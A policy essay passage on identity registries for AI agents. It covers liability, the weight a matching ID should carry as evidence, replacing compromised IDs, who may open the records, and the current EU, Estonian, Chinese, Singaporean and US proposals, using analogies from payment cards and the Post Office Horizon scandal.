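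Liability seems to explain when American shops bought chip readers better than it explains why chips were invented or first used. French banks had put chips on their cards by the early 1990s, long before Visa's American deadline. American banks had covered losses from counterfeit cards for decades without issuing chip cards, partly because terminals could cheaply check each payment with the bank by phone line. In 2013 thieves stole details of 40 million cards from the retailer Target, which also put pressure on shops, but Visa had announced its deadline two years earlier. Many petrol stations, which got extensions until 2021, kept their old pumps for years, as one would expect if they were responding to the deadline.

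To improve agent IDs, liability rules should therefore put the loss on whoever can fix the weak check. For example, an airline should pay if it accepts a copied ID without a signature, and a registry should pay if it recorded the wrong principal.

Liability is harder to assign when the ID is correct and the agent does harm. A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). China's highest court has taken a different approach to software such as chatbots, under which providers are liable for harm only if they are at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). According to the court's official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as a system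 becomes more autonomous. Under a fault rule like this, an agent ID would help a victim find the provider, but the victim would still need logs or other evidence of what the provider did wrong.

An ID could also lead to a company with no money. Hadfield and colleagues discuss proposals in Argentina and Delaware for companies run by AI agents, and warn that people might use legal personhood for agents to escape liability. A registry could accurately record such a company as the principal while the person who profited remained out of reach. Compulsory insurance for risky agents would help more than a better ID.

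### What a match should count for

In 2010, Cambridge University researchers showed that a thief could use a stolen chip card without knowing its PIN. A small device between the card and the terminal signaled to the terminal that the PIN was correct, while the card processed the payment as if the shop had asked for a signature. The receipt read "Verified by PIN". A bank relying on this record would have blamed the customer for revealing the PIN.

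The European Union's 2015 Payment Services Directive guards against this mistake. If a customer denies making a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. Even then, the record of a card's use isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised it. American law also puts the burden of proof on the bank in disputes over electronic transfers. If the bank needs more than ten business days to investigate, it must usually return the money in the meantime.

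The British Post Office scandal shows how much harm people can suffer without such protection. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, mostly on evidence from an accounting system called Horizon. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the accused had no access to the system's internal records. It later emerged that Horizon had serious faults and that staff of its supplier, Fujitsu, could insert transactions that looked like a branch's own.

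A valid agent ID should be given about the same weight as a card record. It should be enough for an airline to send a complaint or briefly suspend a suspicious agent, but not by itself for a permanent ban or a conviction. Before holding Ana responsible, a court should see the signed request, the permission she gave and evidence about whether someone had hijacked the agent. Tripwell would hold much of this, so Ana needs a right to get its logs. If Tripwell had deleted them early, the court could assume the logs would have helped her.

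### Replacing a compromised ID

South Korea's procedure for changing a leaked resident number is a useful but slow model for appeals. Under the *Resident Registration Act* (2016), people can apply if the leak has harmed their safety, health or property, or is likely to. A committee must decide within six months, which it can extend by three. At least half its members must come from outside the civil service. Rejected applicants can object within 30 days, but the objection goes back to the same committee.

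The committee can refuse someone who wants a new number to hide a criminal record or obstruct an investigation. A registry would need a similar rule for agents, since a fraudster could claim that a key had been stolen and ask for an ID with no history. The registry could issue a new ID within minutes to protect a thief's victims, and keep a sealed link to the old one so that investigators could still follow the agent's history. For a stolen private key, the registry would normally need to replace only the key.

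### Who may open the records

Hadfield and colleagues don't specify the legal process for opening escrowed identity data after an agent causes harm. American courts have developed a process for unmasking anonymous internet users. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey court required a company suing over anonymous posts to try to notify the writers and produce evidence for its claim before it could learn their names. The judge then had to weigh the strength of the case against the writers' right to speak anonymously.

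Strict limits like these can block legitimate investigations. Domain names are a fairly close comparison. Anyone could once look up the name and address most website owners had given when registering a domain. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, registrars hid most of these details. Investigators of online fraud complained that they could no longer respond quickly or find all the domains a criminal had registered. They benefited from easy access, but their complaint is plausible, because a fraudster who used one email address for 500 domains would once have been easy to trace.

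The same could happen with pairwise agent IDs. If an agent probed a thousand websites for weaknesses but hadn't yet broken into any, no single website could show harm, and the escrow would stay closed. Much of this conflict disappears if investigators can learn that two identifiers belong together without learning whose they are. A registry could answer different questions under different rules:

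| Question to the registry | Answer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Is `K71-QX` still valid? | Yes or no | Nobody, the answer is automatic |
| What may this agent spend? | Its limit | The principal, through the agent |
| Do these ten identifiers have the same principal? | Yes or no, without a name | An independent reviewer, given signs of abuse |
| Who is the principal? | A name and address | A court, normally after hearing from the principal |

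Emergencies need an exception that lets the police get a name first and justify the request to a judge within a few days. The registry should also record every search and eventually tell the people concerned, because otherwise nobody would notice if emergency requests became routine. Some investigations would still be slower than with open records, and a few would fail.

### Running a registry

A government registry would have a clear duty to the public and a steady income, but it would make it easy for the police to get a list of everyone's agents. A company could start faster but might be tempted to sell data. One non-profit candidate is GLEIF, the foundation behind the legal entity identifier. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on its proposal to use verified company identities for payments by agents. GLEIF usually leaves issuing the codes to organisations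 it accredits. Regulators oversee GLEIF, and anyone can challenge an entry they think is wrong. Having several registries under one overseer would also prevent a single break-in from exposing every principal.

EU rules already limit what businesses can request from digital identity wallets, which member states must offer people by the end of 2026. A business that wants data from a wallet must register and list the data it will request, and it may not ask for anything else. It must accept a pseudonym unless the law requires it to identify the person. Nobody may lose access to a service for not using a wallet. These rules would be easy to apply to agents, but it is too early to know whether businesses will obey them.

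Hadfield and colleagues also want requirements to depend on risk. They point out that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Under such a rule, an agent without an ID could still read pages and compare fares, and a person could always buy a ticket without an agent. Protecting people's ability to buy without an agent matters because websites that check for agents may start making people prove they aren't agents.

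A registry that compensates people for its errors has a financial reason to prevent them. Suppose a registry covers ten million principals and each year links one in 10,000 of them to somebody else's agent. If each of these 1,000 victims loses $3,000, the total is $3 million, or 30 cents per principal, which a small fee could cover. If $1 million of extra checks would halve the errors, a registry that pays compensation should buy them because it would save $1.5 million, whereas one that pays none would lose the $1 million. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that compensation needn't make a registry too expensive to run.

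### What governments require now

As of early December 2026, no law in the EU, the US, Singapore or China appears to require every AI agent to have an ID.

The EU's AI Act comes closest in some respects. Since August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act also creates a public database for many high-risk systems, though lawmakers have postponed the related obligations. An entry describes a product and its provider, so it wouldn't show which running copy had bought Ana's ticket or who had sent that copy.

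*Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Estonia wants to spare people from handing a bot their entire digital identity. In the design Ilves describes, each person could request one extra identity for their software, with a code that might begin with 9. All of that person's agents could use it, each with its own limited permissions. A service could then tell the person from their agents. But because the code would be the same across agents and services, it would also make it easy to join records across them. The plan is under discussion, and Ilves was giving a personal view.

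Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents. HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) contrasts this "bottom-up" approach with China's.

China's official policy and technical standards on agent identity are less strict than some headlines suggest. In guidelines issued in May 2026 and translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, three Chinese agencies told officials to "explore" registration platforms that would manage agents' digital identities and hold information about their developers. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may work and to apply measures such as filing requirements, testing and recalls. The guidelines also encourage voluntary credit ratings for businesses that make or distribute agents. If registration platforms later included those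 ratings, agents' identity records would also show the reputations of these businesses.

In June, China's market regulator released seven standards for connecting agents, including one on identity codes. State television described them as a unified identity system for all agents, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). But *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (Sina, 2026) calls them "guiding" standards, which companies don't have to follow unless another rule requires it.

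In the US, the main proposals are still bills and drafts. Senator Mark Warner published a draft AI AGENT Act in June 2026 that would create a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). yam News' *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026) describes the registry as a list of approved suppliers. The Federal Trade Commission would write security and identity standards and certify independent bodies to vet the suppliers. Online platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers would have to let users choose at least one approved supplier's agent. Each agent would also have to be linked to the identity of the person operating it. The draft would protect people's access to services through agents, but it would need strict rules about who could see that link.

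*Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from September that would give NIST a year to write standards for verifying what organisations' agents do and for keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter. Organisations would also keep a machine-readable inventory of their agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to comply. An inventory meant for finding rogue software could then become a condition of getting government work.
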